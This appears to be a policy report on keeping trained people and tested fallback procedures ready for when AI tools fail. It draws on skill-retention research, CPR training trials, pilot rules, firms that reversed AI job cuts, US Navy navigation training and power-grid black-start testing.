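Reviewers disagree about how well people remember tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as a pre-flight check. Arthur and colleagues found that people retained these better than continuous tasks such as steering, while *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* found the opposite. A hospital shouldn't assume that staff will remember a procedure just because it is short and orderly.

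### Overlearning, spacing and relearning

Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. If a trainee needs ten attempts to sort a set of scans correctly, five more attempts amount to 50% overlearning. The extra attempts give the trainee more feedback and make the task more automatic, so it takes less concentration. Arthur and colleagues cite an experiment in which soldiers who practised longer than necessary with a machine gun later remembered better how to take it apart and reassemble it.

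It is unclear how much extra practice is worthwhile. Only 30 of the 178 results that Arthur and colleagues combined reported information on overlearning. These covered a narrow range of extra practice, and skill loss differed little within that range. Overlearning can postpone refresher training but is unlikely to replace it.

People usually retain skills longer if they spread practice over several sessions. When trainees have forgotten some of what they learned between sessions, they have to work to recall it, and this effort seems to strengthen the memory. If they repeat a task ten times in an afternoon, the answer is still fresh from the last attempt and takes little effort to recall.

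People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Wijlens (2019) found this in *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, after training 38 beginners to keep a simulated aircraft level and retesting them over the following six months. The beginners lost skill quickly at first and then more slowly. Much of the original learning probably survives even when people cannot use it immediately, and a few attempts bring it back.

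Staff who start badly may recover within days, which helps a hospital facing months without AI but not much in a six-hour outage. The hospital should therefore give most of its practice time to skills that staff need in the first hour, and can plan to refresh the others once a long interruption has begun.

### Trials of practice intervals in resuscitation

The best trials of how often to practise are on cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and breaths that keep blood and oxygen moving when someone's heart stops. Many health workers rarely perform CPR but must do it well without warning, and a training manikin can measure each compression.

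*Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 475 nursing students to four CPR sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart. Each session began with a test without feedback. All the students held a valid certificate, but in the first test the groups' average scores were 55–62 out of 100 for compressions and 16–23 for breaths, below the pass mark of 75. At the start of the fourth session, the daily group scored 90 for compressions and 88 for breaths, while the quarterly group scored 81 and 68. This comparison favours the daily group, which had practised only the day before.

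That advantage did not last. *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, found that students who had trained daily or weekly lost ground over the next three or six months, while those who had trained monthly or quarterly did not. By then, the two groups' compression scores no longer differed significantly. The researchers suggest starting with sessions a few days apart, so that students learn quickly, and then spacing them months apart.

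They also compared three refresher schedules over a further year. One group of students practised every three months and another every six. For the third, software estimated when each student's compression score would fall to 75 and scheduled the next session for that day, between one week and six months later. At the end of the year, students on the three-month and personalised schedules scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on compressions than those on the six-month schedule. Students on personalised schedules averaged 3.3 sessions, compared with four on the three-month schedule, and their scores varied less. About half of the personalised group needed only two sessions, but 4% needed the maximum of ten.

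A fixed interval therefore wastes some people's time and leaves others below standard. But 250 of the 475 students did not complete the study, mostly because they graduated and moved away. The manikin's manufacturer funded the study, and three of the researchers had invented the scheduling software.

Monthly practice gave the best results for CPR in Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019), *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*. The trial randomly assigned 167 people to short practice sessions with feedback at different intervals and tested everyone after a year. To meet the standard, at least 90% of compressions had to have the right depth, rate and release.

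| Practice interval | Share reaching the standard after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Even with monthly practice, 42% of people did not reach the standard. Performance dropped much more between monthly and quarterly practice than between quarterly and yearly practice, so moving from yearly to quarterly sessions may achieve less than managers hope.

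A smaller trial, *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025), found no difference between three-month and six-month intervals among 43 medical students. Both groups reached a median score of 98%. However, each score was the student's best from up to three attempts on a simulator that gave feedback, which could hide a poor first attempt. Scores near the maximum also leave little room for one group to do better.

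Reviews of CPR training generally favour spaced practice. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* concludes that spaced practice preserves skill better than a single course, though many of the studies were short and several had a moderate to high risk of bias. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, which covers CPR for children, finds that as little as two minutes of practice a month may help. It also warns that frequent sessions can lead many people to drop out.

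There is less evidence on people who run industrial plants. Rigg, Gray and colleagues (1982) noted that people can lose procedural skills within a few weeks, as researchers had seen in chemical operators, astronauts and soldiers. This shows that plant operators need refreshers, but not how often. Controlling a plant by hand involves more judgement than compressing a chest, so the CPR intervals may be too long for operators. A plant with several crews could run its own trial by randomly assigning them to practise on a simulator every one, three or six months, then comparing their first attempts after a year.

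### Setting an interval

A manager can estimate when practice is due from a starting score, a pass mark and a forgetting curve. Suppose staff sort 95% of urgent scans correctly after training, and the hospital needs at least 80% to meet its service target. If t is the number of months since the last practice, one possible curve is:

performance = 0.95(1 + t)^−d

The number d describes how quickly the skill fades. Setting performance equal to 0.80 gives t = (0.95/0.80)^(1/d) − 1. Practice is due after about 30 months if d is 0.05, 4.6 months if d is 0.1 and 1.4 months if d is 0.2. These values of d are illustrative, and an organisation has to measure d for each skill.

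Some CPR data suggest what a real value of d might be. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method* cites a study of 205 medical students who retained 90% of their skill after one month, 74% after 18 months, 62% after 30 and 61% after 42. Fitting the formula to each of these points separately gives a d between about 0.10 and 0.15, which would make practice due after roughly two to four and a half months. Some researchers used the same data to recommend retraining after 18–24 months, because they accepted 70% retention. The pass mark can therefore change the interval as much as the rate of forgetting does.

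To measure d, the hospital could test staff immediately after training and again three months later, with no practice in between. If their score falls from 95% to 85%, d is about 0.08 and practice is due after seven and a half months. But if the staff sort 430 test scans between them, the second score has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Practice would be due after four months if the true score were 82%, and after more than 21 months if it were 88%.

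The practice interval also depends on the shape of the forgetting curve. If performance fell in a straight line from 95% to 85% over three months, it would reach 80% after four and a half months instead of seven and a half. Wijlens found that forgetting slowed with time. Some curves fitted Tatel's accuracy results better than a straight line, but Tatel used the line because those curves implied that skill sometimes improves without practice. *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, a review for an army study, likewise warns that the way planners represent skill loss greatly affects how much training their models predict. An organisation should start with an interval near the short end of the range, then lengthen it if test results remain good.

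When a team's average score falls to the pass mark, roughly half its members may already be below it. If one person sorts scans at night, the practice interval has to be short enough to keep whoever is on duty above the mark.

### What the rules for pilots require

US and European rules require pilots who carry passengers to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. To fly by instruments, without relying on a view outside, US pilots must also have practised instrument approaches and related tasks in the previous six months. In Europe, pilots must pass a check every year to keep their instrument qualification. A US pilot can legally fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying.

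Research supports a stricter rule for instrument flying. Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) retested people after four months without flying. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that their instrument scanning and control handling had held up well if they had learned these skills thoroughly, but their ability to remember procedures, picture the aircraft's position and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. Regulators used this research to set minimum requirements for recent experience. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also commissioned *A Study of the Effect of Time on the Instrument Skill* (Seltzer and McBrayer, 1971), which examined 70 private and commercial pilots.

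The evidence for the exact time limits is weaker. If mental skills had already declined after four months, the research does not show that six months is safe. The 90-day landing rule also looks undemanding. The German long-haul captains in the study by Haslbeck and colleagues had landed more than three times as often as the rule requires, but a quarter still went outside the licence-test limits.

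These rules also barely cover how much airline pilots should fly without automation. In 2013 the FAA issued an alert encouraging airlines to promote hand flying when conditions allow, after an analysis found an increase in handling errors. Europe's aviation safety agency gave similar advice the same year. Leonidov's *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* lists a second FAA alert on the subject from 2017 and a circular on managing the flight path from 2022. The FAA's alerts and circulars are advisory, and an airline can follow them without guaranteeing each pilot a fixed amount of practice. The error figures justify more hand flying, but they don't show how many hours are enough.

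### Live practice, simulators and mental rehearsal

Live practice uses real cases, so staff meet the same forms, interruptions and time pressure as in an outage. It also puts patients at risk. Suppose the software places 2% of bleeds too low in the queue and staff place 5% too low. If a hospital sees two bleeds a day and staff work without the software on one shift in twenty, they will handle about 36 bleeds a year without it and place about one more too low than the software would have.

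The hospital can reduce this risk by running the software in the background. Staff sort the scans without seeing its output, and a colleague steps in if the software ranks a scan much higher than they did. Staff get real practice, although they may take less care if they know someone is checking. Pilots can also practise hand flying in good weather with a colleague watching, and leave the autopilot on when they are busy.

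A simulator lets people practise rare and dangerous events safely. It should require the same decisions as the job, but it doesn't have to look real. Arthur and colleagues found that skill fell by 0.94 standard deviations when people were tested in the same setting as their training, and by 2.07 when the setting changed. Only four results came from changed settings, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even so, staff who would sort printed request forms during an outage should practise with printed forms.

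Mental rehearsal, in which people go through a task in their heads, is the cheapest method. Arthur and colleagues cite research showing that it helps with physical tasks and helps more with mental ones. A night sorter could spend ten minutes working out whom to call and which forms to print if the screen went blank. This would help the sorter remember the steps, but would not reveal that the printer had no paper or that the sorter no longer recognised an urgent case.

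Practising familiar faults may not prepare people for surprises. According to *Training principles to advance expertise*, people retain skills well but have difficulty applying them to new situations, whereas they retain facts less well but apply them more easily. Someone who repeatedly practises one failure gets good at handling it. If the instructor also announces the failure in advance, the trainee never has to notice that something is wrong or work out the cause. The 747 pilots' refresher courses may have had this weakness.

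Varying the practice should help. *Variable practice is superior to self-directed training for laparoscopic simulator training* reports a randomised trial on a keyhole-surgery simulator in which trainees given varied practice did better than those who directed their own. They were retested after only three to five weeks, so the trial is weak evidence about skills after a year without practice. For scan sorting, each session should use new cases, mostly ordinary ones, and staff shouldn't know how many are urgent. Instructors should also explain how the software and the queue work, which may help staff deal with unfamiliar faults.

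Organisations can combine short, frequent sessions with occasional longer ones. *Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation* calls the short sessions maintenance training and the longer ones booster training, which is for skills that have begun to fade. It cites a study in which a half-day booster nine months after a course in newborn resuscitation still improved performance at 15 months. Boosters suit staff who cannot attend every month, but staff forget more between sessions.

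### A year's practice for a night sorter

Suppose a hospital has ten people who may have to sort scans at night if the software fails. It has not yet measured how quickly they lose the skill, so it begins with monthly practice, which would be frequent enough even if d were 0.2. Each person follows this schedule:

| Activity | Sessions a year | Time per session | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 20 new stored scans, review the mistakes and talk through an outage | 10 | 1.5 hours | 15 |
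| Deal with an unannounced fault in a simulated queue | 4 | 1 hour | 4 |
| Sort a real night's scans with the software hidden, then compare the results | 2 | 2.5 hours | 5 |
| Take a test of 40 unseen scans | 1 | 2 hours | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **26** |

This takes about 1.5% of a 1,700-hour working year. For all ten people, it totals 260 hours, or about 15% of a full-time post, not counting the time of instructors and the colleagues who check the live shifts.

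The hospital schedules no practice in the two months before the yearly test, so that the result shows how much people forget. If the team still sorts 90% of the scans correctly, the next session is due in more than two and a half years, according to the formula. A two-month gap is too short to justify waiting that long, but the hospital could try practising every two months. If the score is 82%, practice is due after about two and a half months, and the hospital should keep the monthly sessions. Anyone who scores below 80% could practise weekly until they are back above it.

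## Keeping enough trained people

Ten trained night sorters could cover a short outage. But if the supplier withdraws the software for months, staff have to sort every scan by hand, day and night, while some of them take holidays, fall ill or leave for other jobs. The hospital therefore has to work out how many trained people it needs and keep that many.

### From a service target to a roster

Suppose 20 scans an hour arrive between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m., and four an hour overnight. Each scan takes three minutes to sort, so the daytime scans require 60 minutes of work every hour. One person would never catch up after a busy spell, and urgent scans would start to miss the 40-minute target. The hospital therefore needs two sorters by day and one at night, plus a daytime supervisor to check doubtful cases.

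The roster has to cover 52 hours of work a day, or 18,980 a year. Someone with a 1,700-hour working year who loses a tenth of it to illness and training is available for 1,530 hours, so the roster needs 12.4 full-time people. This total is easy to underestimate because only three of them are at work at midday.

These people also have other duties. If each can spend only half their hours on sorting, the hospital needs 25 trained people. If they are out of practice and take six minutes a scan, two sorters would be busy every minute of the day, so the hospital would need a third, which would raise the total to 32.

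### Forty people become 18

Suppose a hospital has 40 staff who can sort scans unaided when the software arrives. If 15% of them leave each year and the hospital trains no replacements, 40 × 0.85ⁿ remain after n years. The last column of this table applies if the hospital fills the empty posts with untrained newcomers and picks two of its 40 staff at random for duty each night.

| Years since the software arrived | Trained people left | Nights with no trained person on duty |
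|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0% |
| 1 | 34 | 2% |
| 2 | 29 | 7% |
| 3 | 25 | 13% |
| 4 | 21 | 22% |
| 5 | 18 | 30% |

The hospital has just enough trained people after three years and too few after four. If a fifth of those who remain have lost the skill, it has too few after two.

The hospital's ordinary figures don't show this while the AI works, because scans reach radiologists on time and the department still employs 40 people. If managers leave the posts empty instead, the accounts show a saving. It is more useful to count the people who have passed an unaided test in the past year and check that every shift includes one of them. To stay at 25, the hospital has to train about four people a year.

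### Firms that reversed AI job cuts

Some companies have cut staff for AI and then reversed the decision, as Commonwealth Bank of Australia did within weeks. At the end of July 2025, the bank said it would cut 45 customer service roles because an AI bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. The Finance Sector Union, already in dispute with the bank at Australia's workplace tribunal, opposed the cuts, saying that calls were increasing and that team leaders were having to answer some of them.

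The bank then told Information Age that it had not considered everything relevant and that the roles "were not redundant". It apologised and let the 45 staff keep their jobs, move within the bank or take redundancy. Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week looks too small to justify the cut, because it is only about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 jobs. Reversing the cut was easy because the bank had about 2,400 contact centre staff and had barely begun to lose any. The bank later announced further job cuts, of 176 technology posts, as iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles* reported.

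The payments company Klarna reversed only part of its policy. Its workforce fell from 3,800 to 2,000 through what its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, called "natural attrition", according to Gizmodo. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human, but *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that it had only two new freelance agents at the time. It still wasn't replacing other employees who left, and a spokesperson called it "very much still AI-first". Klarna had never stopped using people for customer service. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* mentions a few thousand outsourced human agents.

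In June 2026 Ford said it had taken on 350 veteran engineers over three years to mentor junior staff and fix AI tools that were not working well. They included former employees and people from suppliers, according to Rogelberg's *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (2026). The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) reports that Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said experienced workers had left before passing their knowledge on to the automated systems. Poon was vague about why they had left, and Ford had promoted some of the 350 from within, so this isn't a clear case of a company laying people off for AI and then rehiring them.

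Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality. It had also added more than 100,000 automated tests, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the veterans.

Nobody knows how common these reversals are, partly because companies don't always announce them (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*). Most of the figures come from firms that sell services to employers. The consultancy Forrester says that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, and predicts that they will quietly reverse half of those cuts using offshore or lower-paid workers (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*). Neither figure counts actual rehiring. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* reports that in some studies about a third of companies had either rehired people or regretted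 replacing them, which doesn't separate rehiring from regret.

SHL, which sells employment tests, surveyed 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that 19.1% of the American respondents said AI had replaced them and their employer had later asked them back. That share of the roughly 160 million employed Americans would be about 30 million people, whereas Bussewitz puts the number affected by AI-era job cuts in the tens of thousands. The headline of Hong's *‘AI rebounding’* (2026) instead gives the figure as nearly 20% of the workers AI had replaced, which is easier to believe.

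### How the US Navy brought back celestial navigation

Ships' officers used to find their position by measuring the angles of the sun and stars with a sextant. The US Navy gradually stopped teaching this method once satellite navigation worked better. According to KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, the Navy ended the training in the fleet in 2006 and resumed it for ship navigators in 2011.

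Future officers went without training in celestial navigation for longer. The U.S. Navy says its university training units stopped teaching it in 2000 and the Naval Academy in 2006. Laursen (2015), in *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant*, dates the end of the Academy's courses to 1998, perhaps because some lessons outlasted the full course. The Academy resumed the training in the summer of 2015, after a gap of nine to 17 years, because of the threat of cyberattacks. An Academy instructor said the Navy had moved to computers because they were great, but had no backup.

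The Navy probably still had many people who could teach celestial navigation. Officers who had learned it before 2006 were still serving in 2011, and textbooks explain it fully. If a trained group loses 15% of its members each year, 44% remain after five years and 9% after 15. A hospital that waited 15 years would have three or four of its 40 sorters left, and they may never have written down how they recognised an urgent request form.

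The Navy brought back much less training than it had dropped. Laursen reports that the Academy's new programme lasted three hours, and the Los Angeles Times (2015) contrasts these brief lessons with the full class of the 1990s. Three hours can introduce the method but are unlikely to make anyone good at it. The Navy's surface warfare school in Newport gave serving officers 26 hours of classes and sextant practice, according to Ocean Navigator.

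The Navy started with the people most likely to need celestial navigation, and made it a formal requirement for new officers so that the teaching would last. The Coast Guard Academy had a shorter gap in teaching it, from 2005 to 2008, and later restored it within a one-semester navigation course, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

### Four ways to keep people available

An organisation can avoid rebuilding a skill by keeping some people trained in it at all times. The costs in this table are illustrative and assume that a full-time employee costs $80,000 a year, or about $47 an hour.

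| Method | Example | Yearly cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation through AI-free work | 25 current staff each practise for 26 hours | $31,000 | It does not replace people who leave |
| Reserve with recall agreements | Ten former staff each receive $2,000 and 26 paid hours of practice | $32,000 | Some will not come when called |
| Shared specialists | Five hospitals share four full-time sorters | $64,000 per hospital | All five may need them at once |
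| Junior posts | Four trainees at $50,000 each | $200,000, less the value of their work | New experts take years to form |

Rotation is cheap because the hospital already employs these people, though patients may get a slightly worse service on the shifts without AI.

A recall agreement should settle pay and notice before the person leaves. Among people in SHL's survey whose former employers had asked them back, 51% wanted a large pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security, and 8% would not return at all. Others may be willing but unable to leave a new job. If only six of the ten reservists come, the hospital pays about $5,400 a year for each person it can use.

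Klarna tested a looser arrangement in which freelance agents choose their own hours. Pay starts at 400 kronor ($41), though Ivanova does not say what period this covers. The arrangement suits ordinary variations in demand, but it does not require any agents to work when the chatbot fails.

Sharing specialists reduces the number of standby staff most when failures are independent. Suppose each of five hospitals would need two extra sorters during an outage, and each is without its AI 1% of the time. If each hospital kept its own standby staff, they would need ten people in total. A shared team of four could serve any two hospitals, and if outages were independent, three or more hospitals would be down together for about five minutes a year. But if all five use the same software and it fails, they will all need help at once, and three will get none.

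Hiring junior staff costs the most, but it is the only one of these methods that produces new experts. Trainees have to do part of the work without AI, or they may never learn it. Employers also hesitate to pay for training when a competitor can hire the trainee afterwards. Some large firms are investing anyway. IBM is tripling its graduate hiring even though an AI agent answers 94% of its human resources queries, according to *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026).

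### Entry-level jobs and computing students

A hospital can neglect its own training for a while if others still train experts it can hire. Studies summarised in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) disagree on whether AI is reducing that supply. One found that US employment of people aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms after the release of ChatGPT. Another found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations. A third found that firms adopting AI employed fewer junior staff relative to senior staff, mainly because they hired fewer juniors. In Denmark, AI adoption was not the main cause of the fall in early-career employment.

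Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether the American pattern was new. They compared the change in young workers' employment in exposed industries with the change in other industries, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. By the end of 2025, young workers' employment had fallen by about 16% on this measure. But it had also fallen by about 15% and 18% in the same industries around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI. Older workers' employment in these industries fell in those earlier periods too, whereas this time it seems to have held up. Meng and Chen conclude that the decline cannot be attributed to AI on the basis of these data, though they don't rule out that AI contributed.

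Computing is also attracting fewer students. In autumn 2026, US enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year institutions, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level, according to preliminary figures in the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total enrolment hardly changed and health subjects grew, so a general fall in college enrolment doesn't explain the decline.

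AI probably explains part of the fall, but nobody has measured how much. AlgeriaTech quotes the economist Jacob Light, who said the fall "could be related to AI" and also pointed to the wider job market. The graduate figures have other possible causes, and The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions costs and new limits on federal loans. Quinn's *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (2026) reports that new full-time enrolment across science, engineering and health graduate programmes had already fallen by about 10% the year before.

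Some students may also be learning the same skills in other majors. According to Government Technology, computer science enrolment fell in 2025 at every University of California campus except San Diego, which had launched an AI major. *Computer science enrollment is plunging* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes colleges that teach AI alongside other subjects. But a psychology graduate who can build an AI tool may still be unable to repair a program by hand when the AI is off.

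When employers cut training, any shortage of qualified people appears only after a delay. Suppose a profession takes five years to train people, loses 15% of its members a year and normally replaces everyone who leaves. If employers take no trainees for three years, the number of qualified people stays the same until the end of the fifth year, because earlier trainees are still finishing. It then falls by 39% over the next three years, even though employers resumed training two years before the fall began. If employers waited until they noticed the shortage to resume training, no new trainees would qualify for another five years.

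## Testing the fallback, with power-grid restarts as the model

A hospital may have 25 trained sorters and a printed plan, then discover on the first night of an outage that staff can't open the request forms because the login system has also failed. Testing whether all the parts of a fallback work together requires switching the AI off.

Power grids have the same problem on a larger scale. A **black start** is the restart of a grid after a total blackout, without power from outside. PJM, which runs the largest regional power market in the United States, has had a scheme to pay power stations for this ability since 2002. PJM's *Proposal to Revise the Black Start Service Base Formula Rate* (2025) notes that PJM has never had to use these stations to restore the system. It did not need them even in the Northeast blackout of 2003, because enough of the surrounding grid was still running. PJM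 therefore has to rely on tests to know whether the stations would work.

### How a dead grid restarts

Most power stations need electricity to start. A large steam plant has to run pumps, fans and control systems before it can generate power, and it normally takes the electricity for them from the grid. *Electric Grid Blackstart* (O'Brien, Cassiadoro et al., 2022) divides a grid restart into three stages. Operators first find out what is still intact and choose a strategy, then restore the network, and finally reconnect customers.

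The first unit to start is usually a hydroelectric station or a gas turbine. A hydroelectric station needs little more than an open valve to let water into the turbine. A gas turbine can take its starting power from a diesel generator or a battery. The start fails if the battery is flat, the diesel generator is faulty or the fuel has run out.

The unit then energises a line towards a larger plant. Voltage rises on a long line that nobody is drawing power from, sometimes enough to damage equipment or make protective switches disconnect the line. Operators therefore prefer a short route and connect some demand or voltage-control equipment along the way. If a line on the route is damaged, they need another route.

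The larger plant uses this power to start its own pumps and fans. Their big motors briefly draw several times their normal current as they start. The resulting dip in voltage can shut down the small unit, and the operators then have to begin again. Delay also makes this step harder, because a steam plant that has cooled can take many hours to restart.

Next, operators reconnect customers in small blocks, because generators have to match demand second by second. Suppose a restored area has 100 megawatts (MW) of generators running at 60 hertz, and their spinning parts store enough energy to supply full output for four seconds. If a new block takes 10 MW more than the generators are producing, the frequency starts to fall by 60 × 0.1 / (2 × 4), or 0.75 hertz a second. Unless the generators respond, it drops below 58 hertz in under three seconds, and protective devices may disconnect them. A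 block's demand is also hard to predict, because after hours without power, heaters and refrigerators all switch on together, and a neighbourhood may need far more than usual.

Operators can build several such areas, called islands, and then join them. Before closing the switch between two islands, they have to match the voltage, frequency and timing of the alternating current. A bad match can cause a surge that damages generators and blacks out both islands.

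All five steps depend on one another and on telephones and control systems that are running on batteries. If each step has a 95% chance of working, independently of the rest, the whole sequence has only a 77% chance of working the first time. A company that tests each step separately may therefore be too confident that the whole restart will work.

### What PJM pays for black start

PJM's *Schedule 6A Black Start Service* (2025) sets the yearly payment for a unit:

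payment = (fixed cost + variable cost + training + fuel storage) × (1 + Z)

For most units, the fixed cost is a daily rate per megawatt, multiplied by the unit's capacity and by a factor X, which is 0.02 for a gas turbine and 0.01 for an ordinary hydroelectric unit. The rate was $272.62 per MW-day for the year from June 2025, and PJM adjusts it every year for construction costs. The incentive, Z, is 10%, or 20% for a "fuel assured" unit, which must be able to run for at least 16 hours on a secure energy supply.

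The table shows the payment for a 50 MW gas turbine, the only black-start unit at its plant. The operating costs, fuel value and interest rate are assumptions.

| Component | Calculation | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $272.62 × 365 days × 50 MW × 0.02 | $99,506 |
| Variable cost | 1% of $500,000 in operating and maintenance costs | $5,000 |
| Training | 50 staff hours × $75 | $3,750 |
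| Fuel storage | 6% interest on $150,000 of fuel | $9,000 |
| Incentive | 10% of the above | $11,726 |
| **Total** | | **$128,982** |

This is within the range of $100,000 to $400,000 a year that existing units receive on average, according to PJM's *Response to Deficiency Letter* (2025).

The rate used to depend on the net cost of new entry, which is the yearly income a new power station would need beyond what it earns from selling electricity and related services. When those earnings rose, the black-start payment fell, although the service was no cheaper to provide. By 2025/26 the rate had fallen to an average of $181.55. On 30 April 2025, PJM proposed replacing it with a fixed rate based on the previous five years. (The five yearly figures in its response average $274.62 rather than $272.62, so one of the numbers is probably wrong.) The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission accepted the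 change on 28 August, effective 1 September, according to PJM's *MC Legal Report* (2025). The new rate gives the turbine in the table about $36,600 a year more than the old one would have.

PJM was worried about losing units. About 80% of them receive the formula payment, and most of their owners can withdraw with a year's notice. When PJM asked for new units across its region in 2023, 40% fewer were offered than in 2018. Converting an existing power station has recently cost $5–17 million per unit, and a new black-start unit would take more than two years to enter service. PJM estimated that replacing a tenth of the units on the formula would add $19 million a year to the bill, an increase of more than 40%. PJM had an interest in making the danger look serious, but it is plausible that keeping an old unit costs much less than replacing it. A hospital that lets its sorters go may likewise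 find that replacing them costs much more than keeping them would have.

PJM may be overpaying units that are recovering the cost of new equipment. Monitoring Analytics, the company that monitors PJM's markets, objects in its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) that PJM did not update the rates at which it repays such investment after US tax law changed in 2018. PJM could at the same time be paying too little to keep older units that have no such costs to recover.

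PJM's black-start units cost $50.9 million in total in 2025, down 31% from 2024. PJM's region has 67 million people (E&E News, *Electricity costs in PJM climbed 56% in 2025*, 2026), so the cost was about 76 cents a person. Monitoring Analytics (2026) put the cost for the first half of 2026 at $22 million, or 6 cents per megawatt-hour. At that rate, a household using 10 megawatt-hours a year pays about 60 cents a year. If the units would save $10 billion by shortening a total blackout, they are worth $50.9 million a year as long as the yearly chance of such a blackout is above about 0.5%.

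### Payment stops after 13 months without a passed test

A PJM unit qualifies for payment only if it has passed a test within the past 13 months. The yearly test must show that the unit can start and run without a connection to the grid. A fuel-assured unit that can burn two fuels must pass on both. PJM also pays for the electricity the unit produces during the test, for up to two start attempts, so owners have less reason to avoid testing.

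An owner whose unit fails the test can retest it within ten days without a penalty. If the unit doesn't pass by then, the owner loses its payments from the date of the first failure until the unit passes. The turbine in the table earns about $10,750 a month, so a two-month repair would cost its owner about $21,500. If the owner doesn't make the repairs within 90 days of the test's due date, the unit stops qualifying as a black-start unit, though PJM can extend this period by up to a year without restoring the payments. An owner on the ordinary formula can also forfeit up to a year's payments for the time when the unit could not do its job.

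These penalties are tiny compared with the damage from a long blackout. The rule is useful mainly because the approval expires automatically, so nobody has to prove that a unit is broken. PJM's *Review of Black Start Formula and Cost Components* (2024) explains that PJM records the tests and tells its payments department to stop paying if a unit doesn't meet the requirements.

A hospital could adopt the same rule and treat any fallback without a successful test in the past 13 months as unavailable. It could then refuse to give the AI more work until staff pass a new test. If it pays an outside firm to sort scans during outages, the contract could suspend the monthly fee in the same way.

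PJM also allows a plant to take only one black-start unit out of service at a time for planned maintenance, unless it has special approval. The hospital's equivalent would be a rule that its trained night sorters can't all take leave in the same week.

### Texas in 2021 and Iberia in 2025

PJM lets the owner choose when to run the yearly test. A unit could pass every year in mild weather and still fail in the conditions that cause a blackout.

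Texas came close to having to restart its whole grid in February 2021. Severe cold shut down power stations and left about 4.5 million people without electricity, and operators had to cut off customers to keep the grid from collapsing. More than half of the state's black-start units had outages or other problems at some point during the freeze. If the grid had collapsed, the cold that caused the blackout would also have disabled part of the fallback. PJM cites a later study of the Texas freeze, by federal and industry regulators, as one of the reports that recommend black-start units with secure fuel supplies.

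Suppose a unit is broken 5% of the time in ordinary conditions and has an additional 50% chance of failing in severe cold. If half of all blackouts happen in severe cold, the unit will fail in about 29% of blackouts. Even if tests in mild weather eliminated every ordinary failure, the unit would still fail in 25% of blackouts. The owner could reduce that 25% only by testing in cold weather or by protecting the equipment from the cold.

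At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a chain of rising voltages and disconnected generators blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Both countries then had to carry out a real restart. Power Peak Digest's summary of the official factual report says that some of the first black-start attempts failed and that certain lines repeatedly disconnected. By 15:30, operators in Spain had eight electrical islands running. Operators restored Portugal's transmission grid by 00:22, just under 12 hours after the blackout, and Spain's by 04:00, after about fifteen and a half hours.

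Some customers were still without power after the grid was restored. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that all its substations had power by 04:00 and that 99.95% of demand was back by 07:00. An organisation that declares a test successful when its systems restart would, in this case, have declared success three hours too early.

The restart also had outside help. *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, credits hydroelectric plants and links with France and Morocco. Operators rebuilt a large grid in less than a day, but the recovery doesn't show how long they would have taken if France had also lost power.

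The failed attempts in Spain are a good reason to have several units and routes, and to keep a margin in fuel reserves. O'Brien and colleagues list 27 major blackouts from 2001 to 2021, most of which did not involve a complete collapse. Nineteen of the 27 lasted 12 hours or less. PJM's 16-hour requirement would cover those, but Spain needed almost 16 hours just to re-energise its transmission grid.

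According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the official final report recommends black-start tests every three years and after significant changes to voltage regulators or protective systems. Testing after changes is especially useful for AI, because a supplier's update or a new login system can break a fallback that recently passed a test.

By 31 December 2026, Great Britain's system operator must be able to restore 60% of electricity demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. Unlike a test of a single unit, this standard measures the service customers receive and how long they wait for it, and a hospital's service target should measure the same things for patients.

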